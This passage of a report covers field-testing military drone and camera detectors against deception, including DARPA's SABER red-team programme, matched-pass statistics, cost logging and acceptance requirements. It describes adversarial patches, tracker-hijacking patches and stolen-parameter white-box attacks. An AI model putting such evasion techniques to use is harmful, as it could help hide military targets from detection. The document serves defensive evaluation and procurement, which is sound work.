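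The cheap alterations might also stop working sooner. The team's statistical comparison distinguished recordings with static, lower volume or a lower sampling rate from normal speech, but recordings with optimised noise were much harder to distinguish. A defender could learn to flag the cheap alterations, or train the model on recordings with many sampling rates. The method that works best on the first day may therefore not be the cheapest over a month.

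Image tests only partly support the preference for simple methods. Random colours on a car roof and noise tiled over a drone achieved much of the effect of a computed pattern. But optimisation was worth paying for in the close-range tests on people, where insulation placed at random in a coat hid them far less often than the optimised arrangement, and random patterns on clothing did almost nothing against paired visible and thermal cameras.

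RAND's conclusion is also narrower than it may appear. The study examined only false negatives and left decoys for later work, so it can't show whether an optimised decoy would be better value than a plywood one. Its detectors for camera images all used Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015. Newer detectors can be fooled too, at least in simulation, where the Fraunhofer clothing patterns worked on YOLO versions from 2024 and 2025.

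The study also assumed a distant sensor, which in its main scenario was on an aircraft 250 kilometres away. Many of the drones now used to hunt trucks in Ukraine come much closer. CSIS reports that Ukrainian systems recognise targets from an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions, so this difference matters less for printed patches than it might seem.

RAND's flights tested only paper sheets. An A0 sheet covers only a fifth of the length of a six-metre truck, so the sheets' failure is weak evidence that a pattern covering the whole vehicle would also fail. Nobody has published a test of such a pattern on a full-size truck at the distance of those flights.

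## Running a field trial that measures the cost

A buyer who needs to know how often a detector finds a truck under camouflage netting, or mistakes a decoy for a real target, has to run a field trial with that detector. The trial must also record what the red team, the testers who play the opponent, spent on each deception.

### DARPA's SABER exercises

SABER is the main current attempt to test military AI against deception in the field. DARPA announced the two-year programme in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), explaining that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers have focused too much on the model. An opponent can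 also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

The red team will combine physical manufacturing and printing, adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. The call for bids, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), allows the team to steal a model's parameters by hacking and use them to design a better attack. It forbids hacking the steering directly, because that bypasses the AI.

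| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Test vehicle | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal camera, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras, thermal camera |
| Red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

The drone exercise is more relevant to hiding trucks. The ground vehicle uses its sensors to find a route, so slowing it down shows little about whether a pattern can hide a target.

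The red team starts without passwords, planted backdoors or model parameters. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team will get general information about each system, and that the exercises will compare white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. The team may also get a surrogate system, but bidders should prepare their own surrogates.

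Each exercise consists of four experiments, each at least a week long, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. DARPA then expects the team's score to rise 10%, 20% and finally 40% above that baseline. The score is

1 / (*a* × *P* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *C*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1, and DARPA can change them between exercises.

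Few military tests put a price on an attack at all, but this formula can score doing nothing above a successful attack. With equal weights, an attack that stops the vehicle completely at the maximum time and cost scores 1 ÷ ⅔, or 1.5. Doing nothing takes no time, costs nothing and leaves *P* at 1, so it scores 3. The successful attack scores higher only if the weight on performance exceeds one half. A buyer would learn more from seeing performance, time and cost reported separately.

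DARPA has awarded at least three contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems will develop all four kinds of technique. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May and leads the work on physical attacks. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists a Lockheed Martin contract worth up to $4.7 million, running from February 2026 to January 2028.

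BAE's contract was for $3,888,370, according to the award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). DARPA agreed to reimburse BAE's costs instead of fixing a price, partly because there was little or no historical data for estimating the labour. DARPA routinely uses such contracts for research, so this wording may be standard, but a well-kept cost log would help supply the missing data.

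No SABER results were public by early December 2026, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish any. If the programme's schedule is counted from the February contracts, the ground exercise began in June 2026 and the drone exercise will run from March to November 2027. Evidence about hiding targets from drones is therefore unlikely before 2027.

### Fix the system, the mission and the thresholds

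A buyer running its own trial first records the model version, camera, detection threshold and tracking software, and keeps them unchanged through the last flight. The buyer also writes down the mission, for example that the software must raise an alarm for a truck beside a road before the drone comes within 300 metres, and should specify whether a detection with the wrong label counts.

If the supplier updates the model halfway through the trial, the detection rate for the bare truck may jump from one day to the next. The test team will notice only if it flies over a bare truck every day. If someone lowers the threshold after seeing the patched flights, passes over the same ground with no vehicle on it will produce more false alarms.

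The mission also determines which errors matter. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, recommends measuring whether errors in perception lead to unsafe plans or actions, not just how accurate the classifier is. The team should record whether an attack drone commits to a strike, or whether and when a surveillance drone's analyst gets a usable alarm.

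### Give the red team a budget

The buyer chooses which levels of attacker knowledge to test, from an attacker who has only public models to one who has stolen the classifier's parameters. At each level, the red team gets a limited amount of money, working hours, queries and days. Without these limits, it can keep redesigning a pattern until one works, and the trial measures the success rate but not the resources needed to achieve it.

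A trial that compares two budgets is better than a trial with only one. A team with $500 will probably try paper, mud and old nets, while a team with $50,000 can compute a pattern and test it. If both teams hide the truck equally often, the extra $49,500 bought no extra concealment, and an opponent would have no reason to spend it.

Designers who have studied the model's parameters can't forget them, so the buyer should either have one team start at the lowest level of knowledge or hire a separate team for each level. If information leaks between teams, the "black-box" pattern will perform almost as well as the white-box one. Good transfer between models would produce the same result, so the buyer also needs a record of who had access to which files, and when, to tell the two apart.

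### Build the deceptions and their controls

The red team prints the control patch on the same material, with the same ink and at the same size as the optimised pattern. It can simply cut the optimised design into blocks and shuffle them to make a control with the same colours. Several shuffled versions are safer than one, because a single random pattern may work unusually well. Without a control, the team would attribute the effect of covering the roof to the computed pattern. In Woo and Lee's digital test, covering the roof accounted for most of the roof sheet's effect.

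Before the trial flights, someone should photograph each print from the planned height and check how many pixels it fills. Prints made at the wrong scale, as RAND's seem to have been, work on a computer and in close-up photographs but fail at every range in the field.

The materials also need testing. DARPA suggests glare-resistant printing for patches, because reflections of the sky on a glossy sheet can wash out the printed colours. A patch affected by glare fails only when the sun is at certain angles.

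### Fly matched passes

In a matched pass, the drone repeats its route at the same height and in the same light, and only the treatment changes. Each treatment needs its own comparison.

| Treatment | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Control patch | Bare truck | The effect of covering part of the truck |
| Optimised pattern | Control patch | The effect of computing the pattern |
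| Net | Bare truck, parked in the same place | The effect of concealment |
| Decoy | Real truck, parked in the same place | How readily the detector accepts a fake |

Three ranges, two viewing angles, two kinds of light and a truck that is either parked or moving make 24 combinations. The team flies 24 passes for each of the five treatments, including the bare truck, for a total of 120. Netted trucks and plywood guns don't move, so the team flies the 12 parked combinations twice for those treatments and compares them only with parked trucks.

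The team should randomize the order of treatments within each combination. If it flew every bare pass in the morning and every patched pass in the afternoon, longer shadows might make the patched truck easier to find, hiding the patch's effect. A few extra bare passes in the afternoon would reveal the problem, because the bare truck's detection rate would have changed too.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists viewpoint, lighting, sensors, motion and direction of approach among the conditions that differ between the two exercises. A ground vehicle follows fairly predictable paths, so the red team can point a pattern at the road, but a drone can approach from any side. If the drone always flies in from the south during a trial, a pattern on the truck's south side may seem far more effective than it is.

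Leaving out a condition can make the results look more reliable than they are. If every pass takes place at noon from directly overhead, the detection rate will hardly vary, and a reader may mistake that for robustness. The flight log should record the sun's position, the drone's heading and the distance at every detection.

### Log every hour, purchase and query

The red team should fill in the cost log each day, because people forget failed attempts once something works. Most omissions leave traces elsewhere.

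| What to log | What people tend to omit | How the omission shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, by person and task | Advice from senior colleagues, evening work | An elaborate pattern took implausibly few hours |
| Purchases | Spoiled prints, discarded prototypes | The invoices add up to more than the log |
| Computing and queries | Runs that led nowhere | The server's own count is higher |
| Knowledge and tools brought in | Code or data from an earlier project | The first design cost almost nothing |
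| Time to fit, move and repair | Waiting, rehanging, cleaning | Gaps between flights are longer than the logged work |

DARPA plans to count computing in the red team's score and has told bidders that research costs will affect it too. An acceptance trial should also count both, but it should record the raw quantities, such as hours worked, and not just their price. Engineers' pay varies by country, and a buyer can recalculate the cost from 160 logged hours but not from a total of $40,000.

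Some of the money pays for running the trial rather than for the deception, so the attack cost should exclude expenses such as the safety officer and the buyer's observers. It should include the red team's own test flights, because an opponent would need them too.

### Score frames, passes and tracks

A frame score gives the share of video frames in which the detector finds the truck. A pass score records whether the software raised the alarm in time. Tracking software, which links detections from one frame to the next, can turn a good frame score into a bad pass score, or the reverse.

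Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, studied attacks on object tracking in software for self-driving cars. With commonly recommended settings at 30 frames per second, the tracker starts to follow an object after detecting it for 6 frames and drops it after 60 frames without a detection. One detection in every 60 frames is enough to maintain a track, so an attack that only hides the object must succeed in more than 98% of frames to erase an existing track.

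A pattern that hides a truck in 95% of frames could still fail against a drone that is already tracking the truck, but it might work very well if it takes effect before the first 6 detections. The team needs to record when each track starts and ends, as well as the frame score.

Some attacks can mislead a tracker in very few frames. Jia and colleagues computed patches that erased the real box and created a false one slightly to one side, which the tracker then followed. In digital tests on 20 driving videos, fooling three frames in a row worked nearly every time, while attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time. *PapMOT* (2025) describes printable patches that make a tracker assign new identities to its targets.

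An attack that disrupts only three frames affects 1% of a ten-second pass, so it would barely change a per-frame score. It would show up in a log of track numbers, because the same truck would appear under several numbers.

### From 7,200 frames to 24 passes

The following results are invented. With the control patch, the detector finds the truck in 14 of 24 passes, or 58%. Each pass lasts ten seconds and contains 300 frames, for a total of 7,200 frames. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the detector finds the truck in every frame of a pass or in none.

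For *n* independent observations and a measured rate *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *n* = 7,200, the margin is 1.1 percentage points, which puts the true rate between 57% and 59%. But in this example 299 of the 300 frames in each pass add no information, so *n* should be 24, the number of passes. The margin is then 20 points, and the true rate could be from 39% to 78%.

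Real passes usually fall between these extremes. The effective number of observations is the total number of frames divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of frames in each pass and *ρ* is the correlation between frames of the same pass.

| Correlation between frames | Effective number of observations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frames are independent) | 7,200 | 1.1 points |
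| 0.1 | 233 | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 48 | 14 points |
| 1 (all frames in a pass agree) | 24 | 20 points |

Even a weak correlation between frames from the same pass makes the margin of error almost six times as wide. A faster camera barely helps because it only adds frames to each pass. Flying four times as many passes halves the margin.

The detector finds the truck in 8 of the 24 passes with the optimised pattern, a detection rate 25 percentage points lower than with the control patch. If the passes were not matched, the margin of error on that difference would be 27 points, so the trial couldn't rule out that the two patterns work equally well.

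Matching passes by conditions can make the comparison more precise. Suppose the 8 passes in which the detector found the optimised pattern were all flown in conditions where it also found the control patch. The two treatments then gave different results in only six conditions, and in all six the detector found the control patch but missed the optimised pattern. If the treatments were equally good, the chance of all six results favouring the same one would be 1 in 32. The margin of error shrinks to about 17 points, which puts the benefit of optimisation between 8 and 42 points.

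These calculations still treat the passes as independent. If all 24 used the same truck and the same print, a fault in that print affects every result, and the trial provides little evidence about other trucks. Using several trucks and prints, and reporting the results for each, shows how much the results vary between them.

This uncertainty also affects the estimated cost of hiding each additional truck. If the $23,100 estimated earlier for the design is spread over 100 trucks, a computed pattern costs $231 more per truck than a random one. Dividing $231 by the 25-point difference gives about $920 for each additional hidden truck. The range based on matched passes is about $550 to $3,000, whereas counting frames would have given $870 to $990.

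Flying 96 passes per treatment instead of 24 would narrow the range to roughly $690 to $1,400, if the difference stayed the same. The 144 extra passes for these two treatments would take five days at 30 passes a day and cost about $25,000 at $5,000 a day.

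## Writing attack cost into an acceptance requirement

A field trial gives the buyer a list of deceptions, each with a cost and a detection rate. The buyer and the supplier should agree before the first flight on which results count as a failure, because afterwards each side can argue for the rule that suits it.

### The cheapest deception at each price

The table gives invented results for a drone's detector tested on a parked truck. The red team had no access to the model or its training images. Each detection rate is the share of 100 passes in which the detector raised the alarm before the drone came within 300 metres of the truck. Costs are per truck for a fleet of 100, so the figure for the computed patch includes a hundredth of the $23,100 design cost estimated earlier.

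| Deception | Cost per truck | Detection rate | Lowest rate at this cost or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 94% | 94% |
| Mud on the sides | $5 | 90% | 90% |
| Paper sheet of random colours | $35 | 88% | 88% |
| Tarpaulin over the whole truck | $60 | 41% | 41% |
| White stripes | $150 | 82% | 41% |
| Computed patch on paper | $266 | 79% | 41% |
| Net | $1,500 | 30% | 30% |

The last column is the cost curve. Plotted against cost, it falls in steps and never rises, because an opponent with $266 to spend on each truck can still choose the $60 tarpaulin. The stripes and the computed patch don't affect the curve, since they cost more than the tarpaulin and hide fewer trucks. If the red team had tried only patches, the curve would have ended at 79% and the detector would have looked robust.

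The buyer needs a separate curve for each level of attacker knowledge, so that no curve depends on a guess at the price of stealing the model.

### Wording the requirement

A requirement based on this curve could read:

"At the detection threshold used in service, the model must detect a parked truck on at least 70% of passes at 300 metres. It must do so against any deception that costs less than $500 per truck for a fleet of 100 and is made by a red team without access to the model or its training images."

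The detector meets this requirement for patches but not for the tarpaulin, so it would have passed if the contract had used the term "adversarial patch" instead of "deception".

The fleet size and whether the trucks are moving also affect the result. With a fleet of 10 trucks instead of 100, the computed patch would cost $2,345 a truck and exceed the $500 limit. A requirement that mentioned only moving trucks would also have let this detector pass, because a truck can't drive under a tarpaulin that covers its windows. That may be acceptable for a drone that hunts convoys, but not for one that searches for supply depots, which needs to find parked trucks.

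The requirement also has to allow for chance. With 100 passes, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is 71% to 87% for the computed patch and 31% to 51% for the tarpaulin, so both verdicts are fairly safe. With 24 passes, a measured rate of 79% would have an interval of 63% to 95%. A sensible rule is to accept the system if the whole interval lies above 70%, reject it if the whole interval lies below, and otherwise fly more passes.

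Picking the worst result from a long list makes a detector look worse than it is. Suppose its true detection rate is 75% against each of ten coverings, and the team flies 24 passes with each. The lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 61% on average, purely by chance. The team should retest the covering with the lowest rate and judge the detector only on the new passes.

The cost limit should reflect what hiding a truck is worth to the opponent. If a truck is worth $50,000 and has a 20% chance of being destroyed in the next month, a covering that halves the risk saves $5,000 on average, so it is worth buying at any lower price. But a $5,000 limit would include nets, which also hide trucks from people, and perhaps no detector could still find 70% of netted trucks. The detector's buyer can instead require different detection rates at different cost limits, such as 80% against anything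 under $100, 70% under $500 and 25% under $5,000. The detector in the example would fail the first two requirements and meet the third.

### A matching rule for decoys

A supplier could meet the requirement for trucks by lowering the detection threshold until almost everything triggers an alarm. The contract therefore needs a second rule at the same threshold:

"No decoy that costs less than $6,000 to build and place may trigger an alarm more than half as often as the real weapon at the same range."

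The $6,000 is the reported price of a Hornet attack drone. If a decoy costs more than the drone used to attack it, the opponent loses on the exchange, at least in money. Some limit on decoy cost is necessary because a good enough copy will fool any camera.

Suppose a plywood copy of a howitzer costs $2,410 with its net and trench. The detector raises the alarm for the real howitzer in 90 of 100 passes and for the copy in 36. The ratio is 0.4, so the detector meets the decoy rule. The supplier then lowers the threshold to detect more trucks covered by the tarpaulin, and their detection rate rises from 41% to 80%. But the detector now raises the alarm for the real howitzer in 95 passes and for the copy in 62, a ratio of 0.65, so it fails the decoy rule instead.

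Retraining on pictures of covered trucks might solve both problems, but the detector could also learn to flag every haystack or trailer under a tarpaulin. A third limit, on false alarms per hour over ordinary countryside, would exclude such a detector.

### Points instead of dollars

Security certifiers have rated the difficulty of attacks for years without pricing them. Common Criteria is an international framework for certifying the security of IT products such as smart cards. Under its evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), evaluators add up points for five factors to get an attack's "attack potential".

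| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
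| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The developer chooses which level of attacker the product should resist, and the product fails if any attack at or below that level succeeds. As with the cost curve, only the easiest successful attack matters. For example, a product that claims to resist High attackers fails if an attack worth 21 points succeeds.

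The next table applies the scale to four deceptions. The ratings are illustrative, and the last column uses the hypothetical $2 million theft from earlier.

| | Tarpaulin | Net | Patch computed on a public detector | Patch computed from stolen parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
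| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 (Basic) | 0 (Basic) | 10 (Enhanced-Basic) | 30 (Beyond High) |
| Cost per truck, fleet of 100 | $60 | $1,500 | $266 | Over $20,000 |

The net costs 25 times as much as the tarpaulin but gets the same score, because points measure how hard it is to make an attack work and leave out the cost of buying the same item a hundred times. The scale suits a smart card, where one break-in may be enough, better than a fleet of trucks.

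Points also depend on the evaluator's judgement. If the engineer who computed the patch is rated "proficient" instead of "expert", the total falls from 10 to 7 and the patch drops into the Basic band. In its own example, the manual gives 1 point to guessing a pass number, which a layman could do in about 42 hours, although its table assigns 1 point for the time and at least 1 more for the access.

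Common Criteria acknowledges that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology, as smart-card certifiers have done. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, compare the general and smart-card scales. Elapsed time is worth up to 19 points on the general scale, and on the smart-card scale up to 6 for finding an attack and up to 10 for repeating it. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) explains that evaluators score the two phases separately and then add the scores. This split resembles the one between design cost and unit cost, but the total doesn't reflect how design cost per truck falls as the fleet grows.

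A points scale works better than a dollar budget where money can't buy success. If nobody can get near the model, a budget of $2 million doesn't help, and on the scale a window of opportunity of "none" rules the attack out whatever its other scores. The scale also rates access partly by how many copies of a product the attacker must obtain, with fewer than ten counting as easy and fewer than a hundred as moderate. This fits captured drones well.

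A buyer can therefore state the limit in money and use the Common Criteria categories for the attacker's level of knowledge. A detector built by further training a public model would fall between "public" and "restricted", because the manual suggests an intermediate score for a public design that the developer has altered.

### How testers treat fake fingerprints

Fingerprint and face readers resemble military detectors more closely than smart cards do, because attackers can fool them the same way, by changing what is in front of the sensor. A person can wear a silicone fingertip to pass as someone else, much like a decoy, or to avoid recognition, much like camouflage. ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), is the international standard for testing how well readers detect such fakes.

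Testers of fingerprint readers group fakes made by the same recipe into "species", such as fingertips made from one material in one way. They report the share of each species that the reader accepts as genuine, and can then report the highest share among the species within a given attack potential. They also report how often the reader mistakes a genuine finger for a fake, as a buyer of a military detector would report false alarms.

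The standard's example shows why an average would mislead. Two readers face ten species of fake. The first catches every fake from nine species and none from the tenth, which averages to 90%. The second catches 85% of every species. By the worst-species measure, the first reader has an error rate of 100% and the second 15%. The standard rates the first reader worse in a security analysis, because attackers who learned about the tenth species could get in every time. It rates the first reader better if something prevents attackers from using that species, but this exception would not apply to tarpaulins, which an army can freely buy.

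ISO/IEC also cautions that nobody can test every fake, because changes in thickness, moisture or mixture yield tens of thousands of possible species of fake fingerprint. Results for one set of species don't apply to another. Truck coverings vary as much, and each test costs more. At 30 passes and $5,000 a day, flying 100 passes with each of ten coverings takes over a month and costs about $167,000. Flying 24 passes with each, then 100 new passes with each of the two most effective, would cost about $73,000. The standard similarly includes repeated rounds of testing to find the most effective fakes.

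A companion standard from ISO/IEC (2020) links these tests to Common Criteria certification and covers minimum test sizes, maximum error rates and criteria for passing. Military buyers could copy that structure but would need different numbers. A fingerprint reader scans a finger pressed against it, whereas a drone's camera may record a truck from any distance or angle and in any weather. An attacker can usually buy a fingerprint reader and practise at home. A fingerprint system can also require a second attempt, but when a military classifier misses a truck, the operator has no detection to check.

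A buyer of a camera-based military detector can save the trial video and run it through each new version of the model at almost no cost. Recordings are less useful for testing biometric readers, but only because many of those readers use extra sensors whose signals are hard to store and replay, so ISO/IEC warns that recorded data often can't replace live tests of whether they detect fakes. Reusing video works for a surveillance drone on a fixed route, but less well for an attack drone, which changes course depending on what it detects.

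### What official rules require

In 2023 the National Academies urged the US Air Force to distinguish practical attacks from academic ones that would not work on deployed systems. The committee thought attacks that need unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against normal protections, though it noted that patterns might transfer from more accessible models. It gave no cost figures to support this judgement, which is now weaker for weapons that crash in enemy territory, because unencrypted computers have since been recovered from Russian drones. The committee also found that defences trained on known attacks were not effective against new ones, and it wanted red teams' discoveries to be used in formal tests.

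The US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a binding manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, took effect on 9 December 2024. It requires live-fire testing, which covers how well a system survives attack, to include evasion. It defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system, which is broad enough to cover a patch or a tarpaulin. Test organisations must also work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to the trained parameters, so that a white-box red team is possible.

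The manual does not require an estimate of what an evasion would cost the opponent. A programme office could add this requirement without waiting for a new manual, because each test strategy must already include a plan for tailoring extra metrics to the system and its mission.

Two US Department of Defense guidebooks from 2025 cover earlier, developmental testing. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that requirements must be testable in practice as well as in principle. By that standard, "no deception under $500" needs a limit on the search, such as "none that a red team finds in 400 hours". The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* lists adversarial testing among its methods. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product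 Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit, has a checklist item on whether the team has tested the system against adversarial attack.

The British equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, whose first part is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, the directive requires security measures against adversarial threats and reliable performance in the conditions the system was designed for. *Principles into Practice*, a training card produced with the ministry's research laboratory, asks project teams how they will define measurable performance targets and thresholds for reliability. A maximum drop in detection at a stated attack cost would be one such target. The directive's second part is not public, according to *Supporting Resources* from the same project,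 so outsiders can't check whether it mentions attack cost.

NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for shared testing arrangements across the alliance, but it is a policy statement and sets no pass mark. The European Defence Agency (2025), an EU body, published a white paper on trustworthy military AI with a chapter on testing and evaluation. In an annex, the agency treats adversarial attacks as a security risk to deep-learning systems.

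### Objections to a price limit

The cheapest successful attack a red team finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum cost, because someone else may later find a cheaper one. A detector's failure in the trial is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass. If a $60 tarpaulin hides the truck, the detector has failed, whatever else the red team missed. If nothing under $500 works, the buyer knows only that one team found nothing within its budget, so the certificate should state that budget. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a precedent, a European standard with skill levels and estimated amounts of work for each task.

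Hiring two teams that don't communicate gives a rough estimate of how many deceptions both missed. Suppose one finds six that work for under $500, the other finds five, and three appear on both lists. If the teams searched independently, the estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10. Together they found eight, so about two remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to think of the obvious ideas first.

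Suppliers may also train their models on the test patterns. To address a similar problem, the US manual requires testers to withhold an independent set of test data from the developers. For physical deceptions, the buyer can tell the supplier which kinds to expect but make the actual examples only after the model is delivered. Training on tarpaulins in general is legitimate and useful. But if the detector finds 85% of trucks under the tarpaulins the supplier had seen and only 50% under new ones, it has mostly learned those particular tarpaulins.

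Deceptions also get cheaper as tools spread. If someone publishes a working pattern, an attacker no longer has to design the computed patch, and its cost drops from $266 to $35 a truck. Common Criteria makes the same point about attack tools that anyone can download and use with little expertise. The result therefore needs an expiry date, and the buyer should price the deceptions again after each model update. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) tells evaluators to repeat their search for publicly known vulnerabilities if 30 days or more have passed before the final report. The trial report should also list deceptions that cost somewhat more than the limit, since a small price drop could bring them under it.

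An opponent's labour may be much cheaper than the red team's. The estimate for the computed patch includes 160 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour. At $15 an hour, the design cost falls from $23,100 to $9,500 and the cost per truck from $266 to $130. If the requirement covers attacks costing up to $200 per truck, it would exclude the patch at the higher wage but include it at the lower one. The buyer should take the hours the red team logged and price them at the lowest wage the opponent could plausibly pay. Wages make less difference to the cost of the tarpaulin, which is mostly material.

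Publishing the results could show an opponent which covering to buy. The buyer can publish the wording of the requirement and keep the limits, the successful deceptions and the curve secret. An opponent could still infer from a bare announcement of failure that something cheap works, but armies try tarpaulins and nets anyway. The system's operators need the details, because a crew that knows about the tarpaulin problem can check covered vehicles by eye.
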